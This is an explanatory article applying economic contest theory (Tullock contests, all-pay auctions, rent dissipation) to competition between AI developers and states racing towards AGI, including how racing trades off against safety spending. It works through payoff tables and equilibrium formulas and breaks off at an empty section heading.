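# Contest theory and all-pay auction models of the AGI race

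## The AGI race described as a contest

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who each spend something they cannot get back to win a prize. Lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars are examples. Over the past decade, economists and philosophers have applied it to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. They use it to work out how hard developers will race, and how much safety they will give up, from what each developer stands to gain. They can do this without assuming that any developer is foolish or malicious.

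### Players, effort, prize and rule

In a contest, each player chooses an effort, which is everything it spends trying to win and cannot recover whether it wins or loses. The prize, written V, is the value of winning minus the value of losing. A rule called the contest success function converts all the players' efforts into each player's probability of winning. These rules differ mostly in decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. A contest with low decisiveness is close to a lottery, but as decisiveness becomes very high, the biggest spender almost always wins. The limiting case is the all-pay auction, in which the biggest spender is certain to win.

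Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can spend 10 or 30, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A developer's expected payoff is the prize times its chance of winning, minus what it spends. If both spend 10, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 10 = 40. If one spends 30 and the other spends 10, the first has a 75% chance of winning and expects 75 − 30 = 45, while the second expects 25 − 10 = 15. The table gives A's expected payoff first and B's second.

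| | B spends 10 | B spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 10 | 40, 40 | 15, 45 |
| A spends 30 | 45, 15 | 20, 20 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. A's best response is to spend 30 whether its rival spends 10 (for an expected 45 rather than 40) or 30 (20 rather than 15). In a Nash equilibrium, every player is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. This game's only Nash equilibrium is for both developers to spend 30, and each then expects 20. Both would prefer to spend 10 each and expect 40, but either could then gain 5 by switching to 30.

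Executives have described a similar situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If the game has the payoffs above, a developer can consistently want everyone to slow down and still race in the meantime. But the payoffs may be different. Fudenberg and Koh show that once the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the profit from going further, a firm does best to stop when its rival stops. In the table, that would mean the danger had reduced the 45 to less than 40. The two developers would then need only to be confident that the other would stop, since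 neither would want to cheat.

### Where the theory came from

The theory began with a puzzle about why estimates of the harm monopolies did in the United States were so small, between 0.01 and 0.07 percent of national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls the explanation he published in 1967. A firm that can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 will do so, and proper accounts will then show a profit of only $1 because the other $99 was spent on securing the monopoly.

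In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking and studied it in import licensing. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could profit from building more plant while its existing plant stood partly idle. She estimated the rents at stake in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, a figure that measures the size of the prizes, not what people spent pursuing them.

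Tullock's formula for the chance of winning followed in 1980 and became the field's standard. At about the same time, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz built models of patent races, in which firms choose how much to invest in research and the first to succeed gets the reward. The AGI race resembles a patent race more than a competition for import licences, because spending to win a licence produces nothing, whereas research that duplicates a rival's work may still make the invention arrive sooner.

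### What the parts stand for in AI

In most of the economic models, the players are firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier labs that each decide what share of their compute to put into capability research. More research brings a lab's arrival date forward, and each lab's chance of winning depends on the labs' arrival dates. In the paper's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of one third. Effort here is compute, but it could also be staff or money, and in some models it is time spent developing. The prize in Gan's model is commercial and comes on top of an enterprise value that every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe.

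Other work treats states as the racers. RAND modelled the choice between accelerating and holding back as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks, including uncontrolled AGI and war between great powers, and found that incentives are likely to keep favouring acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes to advocates of racing a payoff table with the same ordering as the one above: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if nobody races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for being left behind. It then argues that the catastrophic risks of a race should lower the 2 to a 1. Racing is still the best response, since 1 is more than 0. The paper's case against racing therefore relies heavily on the claim that a state can influence whether its opponent races, through deterrence and cooperation.

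The contest changes when the players are states rather than firms. A losing state can steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. No higher authority can impose a rule on both states, whereas a national government can impose one on two domestic firms.

### How racing becomes dangerous

Nothing so far explains why a race should hurt anyone except the racers. The models supply three different links.

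In some models of the race, speed itself is dangerous. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge over time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe at every later level of capability, so a faster lab reaches the dangerous levels knowing less. But a slower lab also spends longer at each level with a hazardous system, so the slower race would be riskier if safety research produced no knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh treat risk more simply, with disaster striking as if the most advanced developer had crossed a threshold that nobody could see in advance. Only developing systems carries this risk, so once every firm stops, the danger ends and the firms keep earning from the systems they already have.

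Speed can also increase risk by taking resources away from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays the arrival of AGI.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), developers choose how tightly to restrain their systems, for instance how much an AI may do independently. Loosening a system has no direct cost and makes it more competitive, but also more likely to set off a catastrophe. The least restrained system determines the risk for everyone, so a developer that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. In a related 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, described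 in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety alone determines the chance of disaster.

The choice of policy depends heavily on which link between racing and risk one believes in. If speed is the danger, halving every developer's compute should reduce the risk by slowing the race, other things equal. If firms are splitting a budget between safety and other work, the cut may shrink both. If the danger lies in loose restraints, the cut may do nothing, because developers weren't using compute to loosen them.

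### Whether the effort is really lost

Contest models usually treat effort as fully sunk, which is nearly true of research compute. In Gan's model, customer service, capability research and safety research all use the same chips, so computing time spent training a model can't be used to serve customers. Developers also can't recover what they spent on electricity and salaries if a rival reaches AGI first.

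A lab that loses or leaves the race can still use its chips to serve customers and sell the AI model it has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops developing keeps profiting from its existing technology, though a rival's progress reduces those profits. So the running costs of research look sunk, but much of the hardware spending does not. Counting an AI company's whole capital budget as contest effort overstates the resources the race uses up.

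Being able to recover part of what they spend makes racing more tempting for developers, so the race need not be gentler than the models imply. If the two developers in the earlier example each recover half of their spending, win or lose, then moving from 10 to 30 against a rival who spends 10 raises the expected payoff from 45 to 60. Without that recovery, the same move raises it from 40 to 45.

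### Whether the winner takes nearly everything

The other doubtful assumption is that there is one big prize and little for anyone else. At its strongest, this prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a fair summary of the argument, though they reject its conclusion. AGI would automate most or all labour, including research. Many AGI systems working together would speed up technology and growth, and economic superiority would lead to military superiority. If AI also improves AI, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and a modest lead can grow into a huge one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would confer "a decisive economic and military advantage". The US government put "Winning the Race" in the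 title of its 2025 AI Action Plan.

Gan's calibration, which uses a timetable from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, shows how acceleration could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. At full speed, the period from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain lasts 18 months, and the first half of the capability index takes about 15 months. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only about halfway up the index when the leader finished. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured such a curve.

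Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a competitor can be first without being far ahead. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a competitor with today's systems but not one that is only a step behind. A lead is also hard to keep. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which favours the follower, and the follower can learn from the leader's model by querying it. They report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, so a state that falls behind may be able to steal the model. If it cannot, it may turn to sabotage or missiles. Military strength may also depend on how many drones and other weapons a state has, and factories need time to build them.

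The dispute is about whether a lead would grow faster than rivals could copy it, steal it or attack it. The objections show that coming first does not guarantee domination, but they do not rule out a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves call the question open and allow that gains in algorithmic efficiency might escape the diminishing returns. The objection that rivals might sabotage the leader also implies that they see the prize as enormous, since a state would be unlikely to bomb a data centre otherwise. A contest model requires only that competitors believe in such a prize, so developers who wrongly expect the winner to take everything will race as hard as if they were right.

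The winner-take-all assumption is easier to relax for commercial competition. Customers can switch to a later model, and Polborn notes that the formula for each player's chance of winning can also describe each player's share of a common benefit. A player who cares only about the average outcome has the same incentives either way, because half of a market worth 100 is as good as an even chance at all of it. How hard firms race depends on how steeply the reward rises with a lead, and it can rise very steeply even when several firms survive.

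### Waste and danger

Tullock and Krueger worried about waste, meaning resources used up in deciding who gets a prize, whereas people who worry about AGI mostly worry about danger from too little safety. A race can be dangerous without being wasteful. In Polborn's main model, nobody spends anything, but the developers may still run a grave risk of killing everyone.

Measures that reduce wasteful spending in a race can fail to reduce its danger, or can increase it. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) lists three ways Tullock proposed in 1980 to make contests less expensive: fewer contestants, effort whose cost rises faster, or a rule biased in advance towards a chosen winner. Making effort costlier may not make an AI race safer, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of resources on the risk of doom changes sign at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris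 (2026), in a summary of that work, reports that when there are few firms, more resources can improve safety because the firms spend some of the extra on it. Cutting budgets in such a market would save money but could increase the danger.

In Gan's figures, when every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, the racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

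## How much research spending decides who wins

In the earlier table, each developer's chance of winning equalled its share of the spending. That is the simplest case of Tullock's formula, which raises each contestant's effort x to a power r and compares the result with everyone's total:

chance of winning = xʳ / (sum of xʳ over all contestants)

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. With two developers, the odds of winning are the ratio of their spending raised to the power r. A developer that spends three times as much as its rival has odds of about 1.7 to 1 (a 63 percent chance) when r is 0.5, 3 to 1 (75 percent) when r is 1, and 9 to 1 (90 percent) when r is 2. When r is 0, spending makes no difference and everyone has an equal chance.

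### How much each contestant spends

Suppose n identical contestants compete for a prize V. Each keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. A unit of effort costs 1. It brings in V times the increase in the chance of winning, and differentiating Tullock's formula gives that increase as

r × p(1 − p) / x

where p is the contestant's current chance. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone spends the same, so p is 1/n and p(1 − p) is (n − 1)/n². Setting V × r(n − 1)/(n²x) equal to 1 and solving for x gives

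x = r(n − 1)V / n²

With V = 100 and r = 1, the formula gives these figures:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

So the two developers who earlier had to choose between 10 and 30 would each spend 25 if they could pick any amount.

The formula holds only when r is at most n/(n − 1). Above that limit, each contestant's expected payoff, V/n minus its effort, would be negative, and a contestant would do better to spend nothing and get zero. The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. At the limit, the contestants together spend V.

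With two contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 2, each spends 50 for an even chance of winning. Their combined spending equals the prize, so each has an expected payoff of zero. Neither can do better by spending a different amount. Against a rival who spends 50, the expected payoff from spending x is −x(x − 50)²/(x² + 2500), which is never above zero and equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 50.

If r were 3, the formula implies that each contestant would spend 75 for an even chance at 100. That chance is worth only 50 on average, so either would rather quit. But if one quits, the other can win by spending almost nothing, and then the one who quit would gain by re-entering. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so the contestants have to randomise their spending, as they do in the all-pay auction.

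### Ratios and gaps

In Tullock's formula, only the ratio of efforts matters. The main alternative is the logit or difference form, in which the absolute gap matters. The odds in favour of the bigger spender are then e (about 2.718) raised to the power of k times the gap, where k measures how sensitive the contest is. The two forms can disagree badly about the bigger spender's chance:

| Efforts | Ratio form, r = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.1 |
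|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 73% |
| 120 against 110 | 52% | 73% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 10 against 0 | 100% | 73% |

The difference shown in the last row has a large effect on behaviour. In the ratio form, two contestants can't both settle on spending nothing, because either could then win by spending a penny. In the difference form they can. When both spend the same amount, one more unit of spending raises a contestant's chance of winning by k/4, whatever that amount is. If the prize V is 100 and k is 0.03, that unit is worth 0.75 and costs 1, so neither contestant spends anything. If k is 0.05, the unit is worth 1.25. Each contestant then wants to outspend the other until quitting looks better, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) gives this kind of instability as the reason economists have used the difference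 form less.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions, or axioms, lead to each form. The key axiom for both is independence from irrelevant alternatives, meaning that how two contestants fare against each other depends on their own efforts and not on anyone else's. If A is twice as likely to win as B, it stays twice as likely when C joins. A further axiom separates the two forms:

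- Scale invariance: multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. This gives the ratio form.
- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged. This gives the difference form.

These don't exhaust the possibilities, and *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of rules that satisfy a mixture of the two.

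The shared axiom is doubtful for AI labs. Suppose labs A and B are betting on different technical approaches, and lab C enters using B's. If B's approach turns out to be right, C takes some of B's wins but few of A's. Jia and colleagues report evidence that the axiom fails in many real contests.

The choice between ratios and gaps depends partly on what one measures, because the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort is equivalent to the ratio form. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 5 points to a model's capability score, and each 5-point lead doubles a lab's odds of winning. Then a contest that depends on the gap in capability is also a Tullock contest in compute, with r = 1. If each 5-point lead quadrupled the odds, r would be 2.

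Fudenberg and Koh use the difference form in an example where two firms' market shares depend on the gap between their technologies. Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops developing it. The example assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. With the paper's illustrative numbers, competition can sustain development for at most about 1.0 units of time if the gap has no effect on shares, and at most about 3.5 if the sensitivity of shares to the gap is 1. Gan's rule, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by a fixed amount, is also a difference form, but it uses arrival dates instead of technology levels.

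### From a lottery to an auction

As r rises, smaller and smaller advantages become enough to win. The table gives the bigger spender's chance in a two-player Tullock contest.

| Decisiveness | Spends 1% more | Spends 10% more | Spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 50.2% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| r = 2 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| r = 10 | 52.5% | 72.2% | 99.9% |
| r = 100 | 73.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

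A contestant's odds of winning are the ratio of its effort to its rival's, raised to the power r. As r grows without limit, so do the odds of whichever contestant exerts more effort, even if the ratio is only 1.0001, and the other's fall to zero. Equal efforts still give even odds. In the limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction with ties settled by a coin toss.

### Where the formula comes from

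Convenience explains some of the popularity of Tullock's formula, but the formula also follows from simple accounts of how research works.

In one account, which goes back to a 1999 model by Fullerton and McAfee, money buys independent attempts at a design, and the best design wins. If one lab makes 30 attempts and its rival makes 10, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the best, so the first lab wins 75 percent of the time. When attempts rise in proportion to spending, this is Tullock's formula with r = 1, however widely the attempts vary in quality. Decisiveness, r, would be below 1 if doubling a lab's budget bought fewer than twice as many independent attempts, perhaps because its teams duplicated one another's work. It would be above 1 if doubling the budget bought more than twice as many, which could happen if a large lab can spread the cost of its data and software over more experiments.

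In Loury's 1979 patent race, spending instead determines a lab's rate of discovery, and the discovery can come at any moment. A lab with a rate of 0.3 a year beats one with a rate of 0.1 with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. If the rate is proportional to spending, r is again 1. Delay also lowers the value of the prize to anyone who prefers money sooner. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the first lab's expected winnings are worth 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05) of the prize, or 67 percent, and the second's are worth 22 percent. The other 11 percent is lost to the delay.

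In Loury's race, whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, even if they win by only a minute. Its decisiveness, r, can still be as low as 1, because competitors choose their budgets without knowing who will finish first. So someone can believe that the first lab to build AGI will take the whole prize, which is a belief about the size of V, without believing that the biggest spender is sure to be first, which is a belief about r.

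In *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed that, under certain conditions, firms in a patent race or an innovation tournament face the same incentives as contestants in a Tullock contest, so theorems about one apply to the others. Jia and colleagues set out these conditions. In the tournament, attempts must come in whole numbers. In the patent race, the discount rate must be close to zero, r can't exceed 1, and the prize can't exceed a certain size.

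The prize in the tournament can also grow with everyone's effort, since more attempts produce a better winning design. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 2 attempts averages 0.67, the best of 10 averages 0.91 and the best of 40 averages 0.98. Some of the money spent on beating a rival therefore improves the result, but each additional attempt improves it by less.

In these accounts, one lucky event decides the race, but AGI may take a long series of advances, and luck tends to even out over a series. Suppose one lab makes advances at twice its rival's rate, and the first to reach a given number wins. The faster lab wins 67 percent of the time if one advance is enough, 79 percent if it takes three, and 94 percent if it takes ten. For doubling effort to give the same odds in a Tullock contest, r would have to be about 1.9 with three advances and 3.9 with ten. Copying would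 lower r, since a slower lab that can copy its rival's advances for free loses less by being slow.

### What r might be for frontier AI

Modellers have mostly picked a value for r. Jia and colleagues note that modellers often keep it at 1 or below for a technical reason, to ensure that there is an equilibrium in which each contestant spends a fixed amount.

If luck matters a lot, one might expect the lead to change hands often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top position, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

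Epoch counted changes in the leading model, and some of these were one OpenAI model overtaking another, so the count overstates how often the lead passed between companies. The dates in its table imply that o1-mini lost the lead to o1, o3-pro lost it to GPT-5, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader and says several leads would have lasted longer if it had required a statistically significant increase.

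The answer also depends on who the contestants are. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months. If the contestants are the two countries, the same index shows no changes of lead. A statistician couldn't estimate the size of the American advantage from that record, because when one side wins every time, assuming a larger advantage always fits the data better.

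Even a perfect count of each company's wins isn't enough to calculate r without knowing what each company spent. With two contestants, r is the logarithm of the odds of winning divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their spending. Suppose a lab wins 60 percent of its contests with a rival, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If it spends 1.5 times as much as the rival, r is 1. If it spends only 10 percent more, r is about 4.3, and if it spends three times as much, r is about 0.37. If the two spend the same, each should win half the time whatever r is, so the lead would keep changing hands even if r were very high.

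Outsiders don't know how much each lab spends on research. Epoch's table estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of spending, because Epoch labels both estimates speculative and the compute that goes into one model leaves out failed experiments, staff and everything the lab learned from earlier models. The table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, which led the index in June 2026.

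Better accounts would not be enough either, because effort depends partly on who is ahead. A lab that falls behind may spend more to catch up, which could make high spending look like a cause of losing. Sport has the same problem. When Jia estimated contest formulas from professional basketball, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches then rest their best players. He also left out games after 31 March, when some teams have nothing left to play for. It also takes a lot of data to tell one formula from another. Jia and colleagues cite a study of the 1986 National League baseball season that found hardly any difference between the leading formulas.

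To measure r for AI, a researcher would want data on each lab's total research spending over many rounds, including rounds when something unrelated to a lab's position changed its budget, such as a late delivery of chips. The estimate would still apply only to competition over a set of benchmarks, and r could be different in the race for AGI, which may happen only once.

### Results that depend on leaving out luck

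Assuming that the strongest contestant wins outright avoids the need to estimate r, which nobody knows, but it can build conclusions into a model that have little to do with AI. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay from 2018, gives an example. Two developers with equal resources each divide them between capability and safety. Whoever puts more into capability wins, and the winner's safety spending determines the chance that its AI is safe. When the two spend equally on capability, either can turn an even chance of winning into a certain win by moving a tiny part of its budget out of safety. Because each such move adds very little danger, each developer keeps cutting safety to get ahead until neither spends anything on it.

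Adding luck through Tullock's formula prevents the complete collapse of safety, but the risk of disaster can still be high. Suppose each developer cares only about winning with a safe AI, and the chance of disaster equals the share of its budget that the winner spends on capability. In equilibrium, each developer spends a share of r/(r + 2) on capability, so this is also the risk of disaster. The risk is 33 percent when r is 1, 50 percent when r is 2 and 83 percent when r is 10. It approaches certainty only as r grows without limit, which removes luck from the contest.

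Goodwill between rivals can also reduce risk when luck helps decide the winner, but not under the sharp rule, where any tiny lead wins. Suppose each developer thinks a safe AI built by its rival would be half as good as one it built itself. Under the sharp rule, the essay points out, safety still falls to nothing. When luck plays a part and r is 1, the risk falls from 33 to 20 percent. The essay's general rule is that a developer should move resources from safety to capability only if the proportional fall in its chance of being safe, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the proportion of value it expects to lose if its rival wins. A developer that values its rival's victory almost as much as its own will therefore rarely find the move worthwhile.

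The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the highest score wins outright, has a related problem. It implies that teams become less safe when they know more about one another's capabilities, because the leading team can then cut safety by just enough to stay ahead of the second. A reader commenting below the essay attributes this result to the same sharp break between winning and losing. The reader argues that real developers don't know who will win and that a runner-up can still capture a lot of value, so letting developers learn a little more about each other is probably not a problem.

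## The all-pay auction and how much of the prize is spent

The all-pay auction is a crude model of research because the highest bid, or effort, is certain to win. But it can be used to calculate exactly how much of a prize's value rivals spend competing for it, which matters for AI investment.

### Why no fixed bid is stable

Suppose developers A and B both value the prize at 100. If A plans to bid 40, B does best to bid 41. A then wants to bid 42, and so on until the bids approach 100 and whoever is behind does better to quit. The other developer then has no rival to outbid, so it should cut its bid from nearly 100 to almost nothing, which makes it profitable for the one that quit to bid again.

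Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, prove that for any set of fixed bids, at least one contestant would do better by changing its bid. If nobody bids, any contestant could win by bidding a penny. Anyone who bids something, but less than the top bid, is sure to lose and would do better to bid nothing, so in an equilibrium everyone who bids at all would have to bid the same amount. But if only one contestant bids, it could bid less and still win, and if several bid the same amount, any of them could win outright by adding a penny.

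The only equilibria left are in mixed strategies. A bidder using a mixed strategy draws a bid at random from a chosen distribution, so a rival can know the distribution without knowing the bid.

### A prize worth 100 to one developer and 60 to the other

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contestants who value the prize differently. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found all the equilibria. A difference in value can also represent a difference in ability. If both developers gain 100 from winning, but B has to pay two-thirds more than A for the same research, B behaves as if the prize were worth 60.

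If A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 60, B will never bid more than 60. A can therefore be sure of winning by bidding slightly more than 60, which leaves it with about 40, so it won't choose a strategy that earns less than 40 on average.

B can't expect to gain anything. At least one of the two bidders almost never wins with a bid at the bottom of the range, and so expects to gain nothing. That bidder must be B, because A can secure a gain of 40. The range of bids must therefore extend up to 60. If A never bid more than 50, for example, B could bid 51 and be sure of a profit.

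A player will choose at random between several bids only if they all give the same expected payoff. For A, that means

100 × (chance that B bids less than x) − x = 40

for every x up to 60. So the chance that B bids less than x is (40 + x)/100. Just above x = 0 this is 0.4, which means that B stays out altogether 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, B is equally likely to bid any amount up to 60. For B, the same condition is

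60 × (chance that A bids less than x) − x = 0

so the chance that A bids less than x is x/60, and A is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 60.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 | 60 |
| Chance of staying out | 0 | 40% |
| Expected bid | 30 | 18 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 30% |
| Expected payoff | 40 | 0 |

Oddly, expected total spending in this contest falls when the stronger contestant, A, values the prize more. Each contestant's bidding depends only on what the prize is worth to the other, because each has to keep the other indifferent. If the prize became worth 200 to A, A would bid exactly as before, but B would stay out 70 percent of the time instead of 40, and expected total spending would fall from 48 to 39.

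The mathematics of the all-pay auction doesn't require labs to set their research budgets at random. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999) cites a result by Che and Gale, who found the same pattern of bids that randomising would produce among contestants who have limited budgets and don't know their rivals' budgets. Suppose two developers, A and B, both value the prize at 100, and each has a budget that is equally likely to be anything up to 100 and that only it knows. If B spends its whole budget, A wins with probability x/100 by spending x, so it breaks even on average whatever it spends. Spending its whole budget is then as good as any other choice, and the same is true for B. Neither developer randomises, but their bids look random to each other and to outsiders.

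### Several equal contestants

With n contestants who all value the prize at V, Hillman and Samet found one equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Each bids no more than x with probability

(x/V)^(1/(n − 1))

A contestant who bids x wins only if all n − 1 rivals bid less. Each rival does so with probability (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)), so the contestant wins with probability x/V. Multiplying by the prize V gives expected winnings of x, which equals the bid. Every bid from 0 to V therefore breaks even on average, so nobody has a reason to change their bid.

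Since everyone breaks even on average and somebody always gets the prize, the bids must add up to V on average, however many contestants there are. The highest bid behaves differently. It is below x only if all n bids are, which has probability (x/V)^(n/(n − 1)), and its average works out at nV/(2n − 1). With V = 100:

| Contestants | Each one's average bid | Each one's median bid | Average highest bid | Average total |
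|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 | 55.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 52.6 | 100 |

As more contestants join, most bid very little most of the time, and a few bid a lot. The winner's effort shrinks towards half the prize, while the losers' combined effort grows from a third of the prize towards half. If only the best project counts, adding contestants makes the outcome slightly worse for the same total effort.

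With two equal contestants the equilibrium is unique, but Baye and colleagues showed in 1996 that with three or more there are infinitely many. This corrected an earlier claim by Hillman and Samet that the other equilibria differ only in who stays out completely. For example, with three contestants and a prize of 100, one might stay out half the time and otherwise bid more than 25. The other two then make their low bids somewhat higher, which makes small bids unprofitable for the third. The average bids are about 35, 35 and 29 instead of 33 each, but the average total is still 100 and everyone still breaks even. The theory therefore predicts how much equal rivals spend together, but gives little indication of how much each will spend.

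Even total spending becomes uncertain when one strong contestant faces several equal weaker ones. Suppose the earlier example has a third developer, C, who also values the prize at 60. If C stays out, A and B still spend 48 between them. If B and C behave alike, the three spend about 46.4. Baye and colleagues prove that total spending is always highest when only one of the weaker contestants takes part.

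### Payoffs without solving for the bids

Developers may differ in how much they want to win, and also in advantages such as cheap chips or a good model to start from. The equilibrium bids in such a contest can be very hard to work out, but Siegel's *All-Pay Contests* (2009) shows how to calculate each contestant's expected payoff without them.

With one prize, each contestant has a reach, which is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. The second-highest reach is the threshold. A contestant's expected payoff is what it would have left after winning with a score equal to the threshold, or zero if that would be a loss. In the 100/60 example, the reaches are 100 and 60, so the threshold is 60 and the expected payoffs are 40 and 0. The theorem requires some technical conditions, mainly that no two contestants tie for the second-highest reach. It doesn't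 require one contestant to have lower costs than another at every score.

With m identical prizes, the threshold is the (m + 1)th highest reach among the contestants. Siegel shows that the number of contestants who expect to gain anything equals the number of prizes. So if AI has only one prize, at most one developer should expect to profit from the race, and its profit depends on how far its reach exceeds the second-highest.

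The formula also doesn't depend on what a contestant pays when it loses, provided it pays something. In this model, then, developers are no better off for being able to recover part of their spending after a loss by reselling their chips or putting them to other uses. With two equal contestants and a prize of 100, letting the loser recover half its bid raises each one's average bid from 50 to about 61, and both still break even on average. The combined bids now average 123, more than the prize, and the loser gets about 23 of that back. An observer who added up the bids and ignored the resale would wrongly conclude that the contestants were irrational.

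### Tullock's puzzle

Economists call the share of the prize's value that the contestants' combined effort uses up rent dissipation. In an all-pay auction between equals it is 100 percent on average. In Tullock's contest with r = 1 it was 50 percent for two contestants and 80 percent for five. Where the contestants are unequal it can be low even in an all-pay auction, as in the 100/60 example, where spending averages 48. Hillman and Riley use this to explain why few groups lobby actively and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. Hillman and Samet add that contestants who dislike risk will bid less, and that a minimum bid reduces the total too. If two equal contestants must each spend at least 20 to compete for a prize of 100, each stays out 20 percent of the time and they spend 96 on average. (The missing 4 is the value of the prize times the 4 percent chance that neither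 enters.)

Tullock thought that total spending could average well over 100 percent of the prize. His formula implied this, since at r = 3 two contestants would spend a total of 150 on a prize of 100. He said of his odd results, "I astonished myself", and recalled that the *Journal of Political Economy* had rejected the paper because it could not possibly be true. When business students played the game with r = 3 and did not overspend on average, he concluded that they didn't understand it.

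Spending 75 each is not an equilibrium, because either contestant would rather quit. For years nobody knew what the equilibrium was, until Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) found it in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. They also proved that contestants can't overspend on average. Any contestant can bid nothing, so nobody's expected payoff can be negative in equilibrium. Somebody always wins the prize, so the payoffs add up to V minus total spending. Average total spending therefore can't be more than V. The proof doesn't use Tullock's formula, and it works for other rules too.

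In the paper's example, the prize is worth 3 coins, r is 3, and bids must be whole coins. In equilibrium, each contestant bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Each bid has the same expected payoff, 3/14 of a coin. Total spending averages about 2.6 coins, or 86 percent of the prize. The share of the prize spent rises towards 100 percent as the coins get smaller relative to the prize, and it is at least 97.5 percent when the prize is 80 coins.

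An early experiment with r = 3 found that players spent 84 percent of the prize. This looked like a serious failure of the theory against the mistaken prediction of 150 percent, but it is not very far from the corrected prediction.

Two equal contestants together spend the full value of the prize when r, the decisiveness of the contest, is 2. If they continue to behave alike, their combined spending still averages the value of the prize at every higher r, up to and including the all-pay auction. Nobody has measured r for AI, but under these assumptions, someone confident that it is above 2 can estimate average spending without knowing its exact value.

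### Spending more than the prize is worth

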